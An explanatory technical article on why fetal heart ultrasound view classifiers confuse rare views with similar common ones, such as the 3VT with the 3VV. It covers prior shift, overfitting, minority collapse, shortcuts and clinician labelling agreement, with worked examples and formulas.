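# Class imbalance and confusion between look-alike classes in medical image classifiers, with fetal heart views as the case

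## The heart views in a fetal scan and what a view classifier does

A medical image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. It tends to do badly when one class has far more training examples than another (class imbalance), and also when two classes look nearly the same. When both problems affect the same pair, it tends to label images of the rare class as the common one. The standard views of the fetal heart in prenatal ultrasound are a clear example, because they come in very unequal numbers and two pairs of them differ by little more than one structure.

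### Screening for heart defects before birth

Congenital heart disease is a malformation of the heart or its great vessels present at birth. The 2023 screening guideline from the International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology (ISUOG) gives a rate of 8.2 per 1,000 live births, and most papers on fetal imaging give 8 or 9. Kumar, Di Cesare and colleagues (2026), in *World Heart Report 2026*, give a much higher rate of 14 to 23 per 1,000 children born. Part of the difference probably comes from how many minor defects each count includes, since small holes between chambers are common and often close by themselves. Severe defects affect about 3 in 1,000 live births, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Standardized First Trimester Fetal Echocardiography*, and the worst can kill a baby within a month.

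Finding a severe heart defect before birth lets parents and doctors plan delivery at a hospital that can treat it. For critical defects such as transposition of the great arteries, where the two main arteries leave the wrong ventricles, *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities* gives a death rate before surgery of 0.3% with prenatal detection and 3.0% without. Most affected fetuses have no known risk factor, so many countries check the heart in every pregnancy during the routine anatomy scan. ISUOG recommends doing this between 18 and 22 weeks.

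Fetal heart scans find fewer defects than they could. Arnaout, Curran and colleagues (2021), in *An ensemble of neural networks provides expert-level prenatal detection*, note that five recommended views can together reveal up to 90% of complex defects, but detection in practice is sometimes as low as 30%. The rate is higher in England, where Huang, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Congenital heart disease in England*, linked national registries for 11,265 cases with expected or actual birth dates from 2018 to 2020 and found that 63.7% had been detected before birth. Detection varied widely by defect, with rates of 94.2% for hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left side of the heart is badly underdeveloped, and 18.9% for pulmonary veins that all drain to the wrong place.

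The 63.7% is not directly comparable with the 90% for complex defects because it covers all structural defects, including nearly 3,000 isolated holes between the ventricles. It also counts every terminated pregnancy as a prenatal detection. The rate was 57.8% among babies born at term and 50.0% among those born preterm. These rates are closer to the 52% in HQIP's *National Congenital Heart Disease Audit* (2022), which counts only infants who needed a procedure in their first year. That rate has since stopped rising, according to the 2025 audit as quoted by a British campaign group, Molly's Missing Views (2025), in *Update 52; NICOR Annual CHD Report 2025*.

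Operators sometimes miss heart defects because they never took the right image or because nobody recognised a defect that the images showed. In *Deep-learning model for prenatal congenital heart disease screening generalizes to community setting*, Athalye, van Nisselrooij and colleagues (2024) report how experts graded the stored images of 31 defects that Dutch screening had missed. The images were technically poor in 14 cases. In another 10, the defect was visible but the examiner had overlooked it. The experts thought the other seven misses were unavoidable from the images available.

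### The sweep from the abdomen to the upper chest

A view is a standard cross-section of the heart, defined by the structures that must be visible in it. The operator gets most of the views in one movement, holding the ultrasound probe across the fetus's body and sliding it from the abdomen towards the head while adjusting its angle slightly.

The sweep starts in the upper abdomen, where the stomach should lie on the left, with the aorta to the left of the spine and the large vein from the lower body to the right. This view is for checking that the organs are on their proper sides, and it does not include the heart.

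The four-chamber view (4CV), higher up in the chest, shows two atria, two ventricles, and the walls between them meeting at a central cross. The operator can check whether the two sides match in size, whether the heart fills about a third of the chest, and whether it points to the left at roughly 45 degrees. *Detection of fetal congenital heart defects on three-vessel view ultrasound videos* (Hernandez-Cruz, Patey and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60% of defects are detectable from this view alone. Several major defects, including transposition, are easy to miss in this view because the chambers can look normal even when the arteries leaving them are abnormal.

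A slight further tilt gives the left ventricular outflow tract view (LVOT), in which a vessel leaves the left ventricle near the centre of the heart. The vessel's front wall is continuous with the wall between the ventricles. In a normal heart, this vessel is the aorta. The next is the right ventricular outflow tract view (RVOT), where the pulmonary artery leaves the right ventricle, crosses over the aorta at almost a right angle, and soon branches.

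Higher still, the views show mostly vessels. The three-vessel view (3VV) shows the pulmonary artery, the aorta and the superior vena cava (the large vein from the upper body) in a row from the fetus's left to its right, each narrower than the one before. The three-vessel-and-trachea view (3VT), the last of the sweep, shows two arches that run towards the back of the chest and meet in a V. One is the aortic arch, and the other is the ductal arch, formed by the pulmonary artery and a short fetal vessel that joins it to the aorta. The trachea appears beside the V, on the fetus's right, as a bright ring around a small fluid-filled space.

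Two pairs of neighbouring views in this sequence are hard to tell apart. An LVOT frame can still show all four chambers, so the aortic outlet is what distinguishes it from a 4CV frame. Some clinicians call this the five-chamber view, counting the outlet as the fifth chamber. The 3VV and the 3VT show the same three vessels, but the 3VT also shows the trachea, with the two arches joining beside it. In both pairs, the distinguishing structures are small, and an acoustic shadow or a slightly wrong angle can hide them.

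These views also have no sharp boundary between them. ISUOG now describes the planes from the RVOT up to the arches as a continuum whose appearance changes with the angle of the probe and the position of the fetus. The trachea starts to appear in frames that still look mostly like a 3VV.

The names and groupings of the views also vary. ISUOG writes 3VTV for the 3VT. *A comprehensive scoping review on machine learning-based fetal echocardiography analysis* (Hernandez-Cruz, Patey and colleagues, 2025) lists five standard views, with "situs" for the abdomen and no separate RVOT. Athalye and colleagues used an existing model trained to label both RVOT and 3VV frames as 3VV. These groupings matter when comparing results, because a model with a single class for RVOT and 3VV cannot confuse the two, and its score does not show whether it could tell them apart.

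### How an image classifier works

A view classifier takes an ultrasound frame or clip and identifies which standard view it shows, if any. Each frame is a grid of brightness values. Arnaout and colleagues shrank each frame to 80 by 80 pixels, so their classifier took 6,400 numbers as input.

Theirs was a convolutional neural network, the usual design for this kind of work. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a high value wherever its own pattern occurs. Filters in the first layers typically pick out edges and spots. Later layers combine those into larger patterns, which might correspond to a chamber wall or a ring. The resulting values are the image's features. The last layer forms a weighted sum of the features for each class, which gives one score per class, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities:

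$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, and the sum runs over all the classes. Arnaout and colleagues used six: abdomen, 4CV, LVOT, 3VV, 3VT, and a "non-target" class for everything else, such as a head, a foot or the placenta. Suppose a frame scores 2 for 3VV, 1 for 3VT and −1 for each of the other four. The probabilities are then about 0.64 for 3VV, 0.23 for 3VT and 0.03 for each of the rest. By default the frame gets the label with the highest probability, here 3VV. The probabilities always add up to 1, even for a frame that resembles nothing in the training data, so 0.64 does not by itself mean the label is right 64% of the time.

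Training sets the weights. For each labelled frame, the computer calculates an error called the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. The loss for the frame above is about 0.45 if it is truly a 3VV and about 1.45 if it is truly a 3VT. The training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of frames, then repeats with another batch. Arnaout and colleagues used batches of 32 and went through the training data 175 times.

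The network learns whatever patterns lower the loss on the training frames. It is not given definitions of structures such as the trachea, so these patterns may or may not be the structures that define the view. Arnaout and colleagues checked this afterwards by mapping which parts of an image most affected the output, and concluded that the classifier relied on clinically relevant features.

### What a view classifier is for

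One use of a view classifier is to check that a scan is complete, ideally while the patient is still in the room, so the operator can go back for a missing view. In a test set of 125 screening scans, Arnaout and colleagues found that only 38 contained all five of their target views at diagnostic quality.

The other use is to choose frames for a second program. Arnaout and colleagues trained a separate defect detector for each view and gave each detector only the frames that the view classifier had assigned to its view. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Assessment of the Four-Chamber View in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound* (2026), software picks 4CV frames from 10- to 15-second video sweeps, and a second model measures the heart's size, angle and position in them.

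Mistaking one view for another does different harm depending on how the classifier is used. In a completeness check, if a 3VV frame is labeled 3VT, the 3VT view is recorded as obtained when the operator never captured it. In a defect detector, the same mistake sends the frame to a model trained on different anatomy.

### Why the views come in unequal numbers

Operators begin examining the heart itself with the 4CV and return to it to judge rhythm, size and symmetry. They often also record it as video to show how the heart is pumping. A two-second clip at 30 frames a second adds 60 nearly identical 4CV frames to an archive, while a still image of another view adds one.

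The 3VT is at the other end of the sweep. The probe passes through it briefly, and getting both arches into one image can take an extra adjustment of angle. Some protocols have not included it, such as the Dutch national protocol of 2015–16, which also left out the abdominal view. Operators followed that protocol when they recorded the scans that Athalye and colleagues studied.

The difficulty of getting outflow tract views may explain little of their share of the imbalance. ISUOG cites a survey of more than 18,000 fetuses in which 93% of the examinations with an adequate 4CV also gave satisfactory views of the outflow tracts. What operators choose to store and what their protocol requires probably affect the imbalance more.

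Only a small share of the frames in a scan show any of the standard views. The 125 screening scans contained 329,405 frames, or about 2,600 per scan, and Arnaout and colleagues point out that only a handful of the frames in a scan may be useful for diagnosis. So a view classifier faces an imbalance among the views and a larger one between the views and all other frames. The usual measure of imbalance is the imbalance ratio, which is the larger class count divided by the smaller.

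### Recall, precision and the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. The one below uses invented numbers for 1,000 frames of three views.

| True view | Labelled 4CV | Labelled 3VV | Labelled 3VT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4CV | 590 | 6 | 4 | 600 |
| 3VV | 5 | 285 | 10 | 300 |
| 3VT | 2 | 38 | 60 | 100 |

Recall, calculated along the rows, is the share of images truly in a class that the model labels as that class. The model labelled 60 of the 100 3VT images as 3VT, so its recall for that class is 60%. Precision, calculated down the columns, is the share of images labelled as a class that truly belong to it. The model labelled 74 images as 3VT, and 60 of them were, so its precision is 81%.

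Medical papers usually refer to recall as sensitivity, which has two easily confused meanings in this field. Arnaout and colleagues report a sensitivity of 90% for finding the target views in the 125 screening scans, which is a share of frames. They also report 95% for detecting heart defects in a larger set of scans, which is a share of affected fetuses.

Accuracy, the share of all frames with the right label, is 93.5% in the table, even though the classifier labelled 38 of the 100 3VT frames as 3VV. A classifier that never produced the label 3VT could still reach 90% on these frames by getting every 4CV and 3VV frame right.

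## Why a rare view is lost to a common one that looks like it

In the table of invented numbers above, the classifier labelled 38 of the 100 3VT frames as 3VV, but only 10 of the 300 3VV frames as 3VT. In a look-alike pair (two classes whose images differ only in a small or often unclear structure), classifiers tend to mistake the rare class for the common one more often than the reverse. The training loss is part of the reason, and its effect would remain even in a classifier that had learned everything it could from its images.

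### The evidence in the image and the prior

Take a group of training frames that the network cannot tell apart, and suppose that a share $q$ of them are 3VT and the rest are 3VV. The network gives every frame in the group the same probability $p$ of being 3VT, so the average cross-entropy loss over the group is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this expression is zero only at $p=q$, where the loss is lowest. A network that minimises the loss therefore gives each frame a 3VT probability equal to the share of 3VT among the training frames that look like it.

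That share depends on what the frame looks like and also on how many frames of each view the training set holds. Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{3VT}\mid x)}{P(\text{3VV}\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p(x\mid\text{3VT})}{p(x\mid\text{3VV})}+\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{3VT}}}{\pi_{\text{3VV}}}$$

The left side is the log-odds of 3VT against 3VV for an image $x$, and the classifier prefers 3VT when it is above zero. The first term on the right is the evidence in the image, which compares how often a 3VT frame looks like $x$ with how often a 3VV frame does. In the last term, $\pi$ is the prior of a view, meaning its share of all images. This term is the same for every frame.

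Suppose the training set has ten 3VV frames for every 3VT frame, which makes the last term about −2.3. A frame with a sharp trachea might be 100 times as likely among 3VT frames as among 3VV frames. This adds 4.6, so the log-odds are 2.3 and the classifier gives 3VT a probability of 91% against 3VV. A blurred frame with a bright spot that could be the trachea might be only three times as likely among 3VT frames. This adds 1.1, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the probability of 3VT is 23%. The classifier therefore labels the frame 3VV, even though such a frame is more likely among 3VT frames.

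Adding more classes does not change this comparison, because the softmax divides every class's term by the same sum. The log-odds of any two classes are therefore the difference between their scores. For a look-alike pair, the imbalance that matters is how common one view is relative to the other, however rare either is in the archive as a whole.

The network learns this ratio from its training frames, and the ratio may be different in the scans it is later used on. Because video adds so many frames to an archive, the learned ratio may depend more on which views operators record as clips than on how often the probe passes through each view.

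### A worked example with one feature

Suppose a single measurement separates the two views, such as how strongly a filter responds where the trachea should be. In both views it follows a bell curve with variance 1, but the mean is 0 in the common view and $d$ in the rare one, so $d$ measures how different the two views look.

For a measurement $x$, the evidence works out as $d(x-d/2)$. If the common view has $r$ times as many training frames, the prior term is $-\ln r$, and the classifier chooses the rare view when

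$$x>\frac{d}{2}+\frac{\ln r}{d}$$

With equal classes the threshold is halfway between the two means. Imbalance moves it towards the rare view by $\ln r/d$. The recall of each view is then

$$\text{recall}_{\text{rare}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}-\frac{\ln r}{d}\right),\qquad \text{recall}_{\text{common}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}+\frac{\ln r}{d}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$.

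With $d=2$ and equal classes, both views have a recall of 84%. When the common view is 10 times as frequent, the threshold moves by $\ln(10)/2$, or about 1.15, which takes it just past the rare view's mean. Rare-view recall drops to about 44% and common-view recall rises to 98%. Overall accuracy rises from 84% to about 93%, so accuracy alone would hide the drop in rare-view recall.

With $d=4$ the same imbalance does little harm, and rare-view recall only falls from about 98% to 92%.

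| Distance between the views | Rare-view recall, equal classes | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 84% | 44% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 77% | 49% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 80% |

Class imbalance does more harm when the two views look alike. The threshold shifts by $\ln r / d$, so a given imbalance $r$ moves it further when the separation $d$ is small. A closer pair also has more frames near the threshold, so the same shift misclassifies more frames of the rare view. At 10 to 1, the rare view loses 40 points of recall when $d$ is 2 and about 5 points when $d$ is 4.

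The shifted threshold is the right one by the standard used in training. Out of 1,000 common and 100 rare frames with $d=2$, it gives about 72 errors, compared with about 175 for the halfway threshold. But 56 of the 72 errors fall on the 100 rare frames. A loss that counts every frame equally does not reflect that a missed 3VT may matter more than a missed 3VV.

### Too few rare examples to learn the difference

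The worked example assumes a classifier that knows exactly where both classes lie. A real one has to estimate this from examples, and if it has seen few 3VT frames it may combine the features badly. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, separate this fault from the shifted threshold. They study two bell-shaped classes like those above, but with many features, and classifiers of the linear kind that forms the last layer of a neural network. When the numbers of examples and features are both large, and the classifier can fit its training set perfectly, their formulas amount to

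$$\text{recall}_{\text{rare}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho d}{2}-b\right),\qquad \text{recall}_{\text{common}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho d}{2}+b\right)$$

Here $b$ is the threshold shift. The value of $\rho$ is 1 if the classifier uses the combination of features that best separates the classes, and 0 if its combination is unrelated to the best one.

Too little training data can make an easy pair of views behave like a look-alike pair. With $\rho=0.5$, a classifier separates two views that are 4 apart only as well as if they were 2 apart. Recall at the best threshold for equal classes is then 84% instead of 98%. When the common view outnumbers the rare one 10 to 1, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy lowers rare-view recall to 44%, compared with 92% for a well-trained classifier.

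Lyu and colleagues also explain why the rare class suffers more from this kind of overfitting. With enough features, training can find a boundary that gets every training example right by moving awkward examples to the correct side. The total amount of movement is limited, but moving the rare examples uses little of it because there are few of them, so training distorts the rare class more. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, more than half of the rare training examples ended up exactly at the smallest distance from the boundary that the method allowed. The classifier got every training example right but did much worse on new examples of the rare class. The researchers found the same distortion with real photographs when they trained a new last layer on features from a pretrained network, using 555 images, a tenth of them from the rare class.

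How many rare examples are enough depends on how alike the classes are. Write $m$ for the number of features per rare training example and $s$ for half the distance between the classes. In the limit of very many features, the theory of Lyu and colleagues gives three outcomes under heavy imbalance:

- If $m$ is far below $s^2$, the classifier gets nearly everything right without any correction.
- If $m$ is between $s^2$ and $s^4$, an uncorrected classifier misses almost all of the rare class, but moving the threshold recovers it.
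- If $m$ is far above $s^4$, no threshold does better than guessing.

In the theory, sample size means the number of independent examples. Sixty frames from one clip of a fetus are far from independent, so for a view classifier the number of fetuses is probably a better measure of sample size than the number of frames.

### Minority collapse

The features themselves can also move closer together in a deep network. When the classes are equal in size and training runs for long enough, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points spread out at equal angles from one another (about 102 degrees for six classes). This pattern, called neural collapse, suits classification well because the classes are as far apart as possible.

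Class imbalance disrupts this even spacing. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified network. They reasoned that a large network can produce almost any features, so they let the features of each training image take any values within a size limit and solved for the best last layer. As the imbalance ratio rose, the last-layer weights for the rare classes moved closer together, and at a certain ratio they became identical. The researchers call this minority collapse, and once it happens the network gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the image shows.

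A rare view is lost to a similar common one because training normally includes a penalty on large weights (weight decay), which limits how far apart the classes can be. Most of the loss comes from the common classes, so it falls furthest when those are well separated, even if the rare classes overlap with each other.

Fang and colleagues then looked for the effect in real networks. They trained standard image networks on two collections of small images with ten classes each, and made some classes rare by removing images. The angles between the rare classes' weights went to zero once the ratio of common to rare images was high enough. In another experiment, they kept only five or six images for each rare class and varied the number of common images. Raising the ratio to 1,000 by adding common images made the networks do worse on the rare classes, although the number of rare training images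 had not changed.

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, worked out where collapse begins. With $k_A$ common classes, $k_B$ rare classes of $n_B$ images each, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights and features together, the rare classes merge when the imbalance ratio reaches

$$r\ge\frac{1}{k_A}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{n_B}}-k_B\right)$$

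For four common views, two rare views of 100 frames each and a penalty of $\lambda=0.001$, the ratio is 24.5. Halving the penalty raises it to 49.5. A heavy penalty can do still more damage by making all classes merge, including the common ones. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) gives a condition under which this happens and recommends a weaker penalty to avoid it.

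Hong and Ling also show that the effect of a fixed ratio fades as the dataset grows, but only if the penalty shrinks in proportion to the number of images. If the penalty stays the same, a larger dataset with the same ratio moves the network closer to collapse.

Collapse occurs with contrastive learning as well as with the cross-entropy loss. Contrastive learning trains the features directly, by pulling images of one class together and pushing different classes apart. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that when one class is common enough, all the others end up at the single point opposite it. *Equilibrium contrastive learning for imbalanced image classification* (Roh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the common classes supply most of the images and so most of the push, which drives the rare classes in the same direction.

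Minority collapse merges rare classes with one another, and the proof by Hong and Ling needs at least two rare classes. The theory could therefore explain confusion between 3VV and 3VT if both were rare compared with the 4CV and the non-target frames, but it cannot explain why a rare 3VT is mistaken for a common 3VV.

The simplified network also uses no images. Its features are numbers that can be set freely, so any two rare classes merge equally readily, whether or not they look alike. In a real network, rare classes that look alike would presumably merge first, but the theory does not cover that. Hong and Ling found clear differences between their predictions and real networks in some settings.

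A network's accuracy on the rare-class training images can distinguish minority collapse from overfitting. Fang and colleagues point out that a collapsed network gets rare-class images wrong even in its own training set. A network that has overfitted the rare class gets those images right but fails on new ones.

### Frames that do not show the difference

In some frames, a shadow or a poor angle hides the structure that distinguishes the two views. The evidence term is then close to zero, so the classifier relies only on the prior and labels every such frame as the common view.

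Suppose 30% of 3VT frames show neither the trachea nor the point where the two arches meet, and look just like some 3VV frames. Recall for 3VT, the rare view, then cannot exceed 70% unless the classifier also labels those 3VV frames as 3VT.

In *View Classification and Object Detection in Cardiac Ultrasound to Localize Valves*, Gol Gungor, Rao and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on ten adult heart views. It did worst on the apical five-chamber view, which shows the four chambers plus the aorta, much as the fetal LVOT view does. While the heart contracts, the aorta can become so small in some frames of a clip that the image looks like a four-chamber view.

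Shrinking the frames can remove the structure too. At the size Arnaout and colleagues used, a fetal trachea may cover only a few pixels.

Heart defects also make views harder to recognize, because the structure that defines a view may be missing or malformed. In *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026), a model that picks out heart views had a recall of 75.7% in healthy fetuses and 58.4% in those with heart disease. Abnormal hearts are scarce in most training sets, which may explain some of this drop.

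### What more data, reweighting and better images can cure

These causes can produce the same row in a confusion matrix but need different remedies. In the table, "reweighting" means making each rare image count more during training.

| Cause | More rare examples | Reweighting or moving the threshold | Better images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | Partly, by lowering the ratio | Yes | Partly, by making the views more distinct |
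| Too few rare examples | Yes | Mostly no | Partly, since a clearer difference takes fewer examples to learn |
| Minority collapse | Yes, if the ratio falls far enough | Reweighting can; moving the threshold cannot | Probably not |
| Missing structure | No | No | Yes |

Moving the threshold cannot repair badly combined features, because in the theory of Lyu and colleagues it changes $b$ but not $\rho$. In that theory, error rates rise as the rare class gets rarer, even with the best possible threshold. After minority collapse, a new threshold cannot separate the rare classes from one another either, because their scores are identical.

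When a frame doesn't show the structures that distinguish the two views, reweighting only changes which view is mislabeled, because it adds no information. The classifier then labels the ambiguous 3VT frames correctly but mislabels the 3VV frames that look like them. That might still be worthwhile if one mistake is worse than the other.

Reweighting helps on some medical images. Mohammad, Kasım and Günther (2026), in *DAL*, combined it with a stricter training target for rare classes. This raised average recall across classes on skin, eye and gut images, though performance on the common classes fell slightly.

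Testing a different classifier on the same images can show whether they contain enough information to tell similar classes apart. *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound* makes this comparison for the severity of defects rather than for views. A classifier that chose directly between healthy, non-critical and critical hearts found 18.8% of the non-critical defects. A two-stage version found 68.8% on the same test set, so most of those scans contained usable evidence. The percentages are consistent with 3 and 11 out of 16 cases, which is too few to estimate the size of the gain reliably.

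### Shortcuts

A classifier can lower its loss by learning shortcuts, which are patterns that correlate with a label but have nothing to do with anatomy. Zoom could be a shortcut, since operators may zoom in more for one view than for another. Gestational age could be one too, if a hospital records one view mainly at later scans, and so could the ultrasound machine. The Dutch scans, for example, were made under a protocol without the 3VT, so pooling them with scans from a hospital that did record it would tie the 3VT to that hospital's equipment.

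A shortcut changes the log-odds as any other evidence does. In the example with $d=2$ and a ratio of 10 to 1, suppose operators zoomed in on 80% of the 3VT frames and 20% of the 3VV frames. Zoom then adds $\ln 4$ to the log-odds in favour of 3VT, and its absence subtracts the same amount. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 3VT recall rises from 44% to about 60%. At a hospital where nobody zooms in, it falls to about 20%, but a test on patients from the first hospital would not reveal this drop.

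A classifier is more likely to learn a shortcut for the rare view, relying on signs of the operator or machine instead of the anatomy, because a handful of operators or machines may have produced most of its examples. Adding frames from other hospitals would weaken this shortcut, while adding more from the same source would strengthen it.

Gol Gungor and colleagues discarded the text around the ultrasound image before training, because a classifier could have used it as a shortcut. They also saw that a zoomed five-chamber view can look like an apical three-chamber view, so zoom can cause confusion as well as help.

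Megahed, Erman and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Classification of First-Trimester Fetal Heart Views Using Ultrasound-Specific Self-Supervised Learning*, cropped off the strip with patient details but kept the rest of the frame. They feared that cropping to the heart would remove background that helps the network recognise frames with no standard view. That seems reasonable for a frame that shows a leg, but when the network has to tell 3VV from 3VT, the background may carry little information except about the operator's habits.

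### Does similarity matter more than frequency?

Some evidence suggests that class counts matter less than the argument so far implies. In the adult study by Gol Gungor and colleagues, the worst-classified view was the five-chamber view, which had 428 clips, while the rarest view had only 74. A view taken from below the ribs had a similar number of clips, 451, but was not among the three worst. In *EV9V* (2026), a study of nine adult heart views, a view's frequency was only moderately related to how well the models classified it.

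Similar errors occur in heart MRI. *ConvFormer3D-TAP* (2026) mainly confused neighbouring views that look alike at some moments of the heartbeat. In the largest such error, 5.5% of one view was labelled as another. The study reports no sign of collapse into the most common class.

The log-odds formula is consistent with much of this, because it depends on the ratio of examples between the two views in a pair. The five-chamber view was far from the rarest in its dataset, but its look-alike, the four-chamber view, had 2,028 clips, nearly five times as many. A classifier can learn to recognize a rare view from few examples if it resembles no other view. Ranking views by overall frequency ignores which ones look alike, so it can hide the effect of imbalance.

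The same adult study also has some evidence that frequency matters. After the five-chamber view, the next-worst views were the two with the fewest clips, 250 and 74. Gol Gungor and colleagues attribute this to large differences between patients that the training data did not cover, which is a shortage of examples rather than a resemblance between views.

Similarity causes the errors, and imbalance shifts most of them onto the rare view and makes that view's total much larger. A well-trained classifier could separate two views that never looked alike, however rare one of them was. If the views looked alike but were equally common, it would still mistake each for the other.

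To measure how much of the lost recall comes from imbalance and how much from similarity, one could train the same network several times on one pair of views, with the same rare frames each time and a varying number of common ones, and compare the results on a fixed set of test images. Observing more classifiers at whatever ratio their archives have would not settle this. If rare-view recall is 84% with equal classes, then by the formula $d$ is 2, recall at 10 to 1 should be about 44%, and moving the threshold back should restore 84%. A recall of 60% with equal classes would suggest that similarity is the main problem, since correcting for the ratio could at best restore recall to 60%.

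If recall falls further than the formula predicts, or moving the threshold does not restore it, the network has probably learned worse features. Repeating the test at a fixed ratio with frames from more fetuses would show whether more examples fix that. Clinicians could then label the frames that are still misclassified, seeing each one without the rest of the sweep. If they cannot tell the two views apart either, the frame probably lacks the information needed to distinguish them.

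## Getting clinicians' labels for views that look alike

A classifier learns to tell 3VV from 3VT using frames that clinicians have labelled, and researchers often test it against labels from the same clinicians. The reference standard is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct in the test, along with the procedure that produced them. If clinicians disagree about which of two views a frame shows, their disagreement affects both the training labels and the reference standard.

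A sound procedure starts with a written rule for each view. Two or more clinicians then label the frames independently, and the researchers measure how well the clinicians agree on each pair of views. Someone settles the disagreements where possible, and the team decides what to do with frames that stay disputed.

### A written rule for each view

A labelling rule usually lists the structures a frame must show. In *Multiview and Multiclass Image Segmentation using Deep Learning in Fetal Echocardiography* (2021), a 4CV image of a normal heart had to show a complete rib on each side of the chest, the chambers, the valves between the atria and ventricles, the descending aorta and the spine. A 3VT image had to show the pulmonary artery, the aorta, the superior vena cava, the trachea and the spine. The finer scheme in *AI supported fetal echocardiography with quality assessment* covers 28 structures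 across eight views and scores each structure's clarity from 1 to 10.

For a look-alike pair, the labelling rule also has to cover frames that fall between the two views. If the two arches are visible but the trachea is in shadow, a rule based on visible structures would exclude the frame from the 3VT class, while a rule based on probe position would include it. The earlier example, in which 30% of 3VT frames showed neither the trachea nor the meeting point of the arches, is possible only under a rule based on probe position.

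*Prenatal detection of congenital heart defects* (Patey, Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a planned collection of 16,400 scans. The protocol classifies frames as standard, parastandard or transitional according to the structures they show.

Labeling rules written for normal hearts can fail on abnormal ones. If a defect leaves the fetus with one great artery instead of two, no frame can show the three vessels that define a 3VV. The rules should include separate wording for abnormal hearts, perhaps based on where the frame comes in the sweep. Otherwise, clinicians have to improvise labels for abnormal hearts, which are the most important scans.

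### Labelling independently

Each clinician should label without seeing anyone else's labels, and should label some frames twice. In *Reducing Bias in AI Models for Fetal Heart Ultrasound* (Papageorghiou, Noble and colleagues, 2025), two cardiologists independently labelled 4,539 frames from ten heart sweeps, and one of them relabelled them two weeks later.

Asking clinicians to label the same frames twice helps to show whether they disagree because they are careless or because they follow different rules. In *Developing Clinical Artificial Intelligence for Obstetric Ultrasound to Improve Access*, which covers general obstetric scans, two annotators labelled 18,717 frames. When they relabelled frames, one gave exactly the same labels 84% of the time and the other 91%, but they matched each other only 71% of the time. Each annotator was fairly consistent, so part of their disagreement probably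 came from understanding the labels differently, which a clearer rule could reduce.

Some apparent disagreement in labels comes from typing errors. Azzam, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Frame-Level View and Image-Quality Annotation Tool for Fetal Echocardiography*, checked spreadsheets in which cardiologists had typed the frame numbers where each view began and ended. Of 1,746 files, 6.2% had a serious entry error. These errors were more common in scans of hearts with defects (10.9% of files) than in normal scans (3.4%), and they included 2,602 frames with two conflicting labels. Software that attaches the label to the frame on screen prevents these errors, but a clinician can still misjudge the view.

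### Measuring agreement for each pair

Two clinicians who label mostly 4CV frames will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement they would reach if each gave out labels at random in their usual proportions:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table below uses invented numbers for two clinicians and 1,000 frames.

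| Clinician A's label | B says 4CV | B says 3VV | B says 3VT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4CV | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 3VV | 0 | 270 | 30 |
| 3VT | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Clinicians A and B agree on 930 of 1,000 frames, so $p_o$ is 0.93. A uses the three labels for 60%, 30% and 10% of frames, and B uses them for 60%, 31% and 9%. Multiplying the two clinicians' shares for each view and adding the products gives $p_e=0.462$, so kappa is 0.87, which looks excellent.

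However, all 70 disagreements are between 3VV and 3VT. On the 400 frames in those two classes, agreement is 82.5%, chance agreement is about 64%, and kappa is only 0.52. Of the 130 frames that at least one clinician labeled 3VT, only 60 were given that label by both. Readers of a paper that reported only the overall kappa would not see that agreement is lower for these two views.

Kappa also depends on how common each view is. Two readers who each label 90% of the frames of either view correctly, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of frames whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.64 if the views are equally common but 0.39 if one frame in ten is a 3VT, although the readers are just as accurate in both cases. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and rises from 0.64 to 0.74 in the same example. Publishing the whole table of counts is safer because anyone can calculate either statistic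 from it.

In a study by Azzam and colleagues, cardiologists labelled 25 fetal heart scans in a spreadsheet, and three to five months later a partly different group labelled the same scans with new software. The two sets of labels agreed on 78.5% of frames, with a kappa of 0.64 and an AC1 of 0.76. Agreement was 86.3% in normal hearts and 72.9% in hearts with defects. It was lowest for frames labelled RVOT, 3VV or 3VT in the software, which were often labelled in the spreadsheet as a neighbouring view or as none of the target views.

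These figures do not isolate how much two cardiologists differ, because the software and some of the readers changed together. The software labels also divided each clip into an average of 3.6 segments instead of 1.5, so some of the disagreement may be about the exact frame at which one view becomes the next.

*Novel foetal echocardiographic image processing software (5D Heart)* reports much higher kappas. Two less experienced doctors agreed with an expert at 0.93 and 0.96 for the 3VT and at 0.80 and 0.82 for the RVOT. The doctors used software to obtain eight planes, which did not include the 3VV, so nobody had to choose between 3VV and 3VT.

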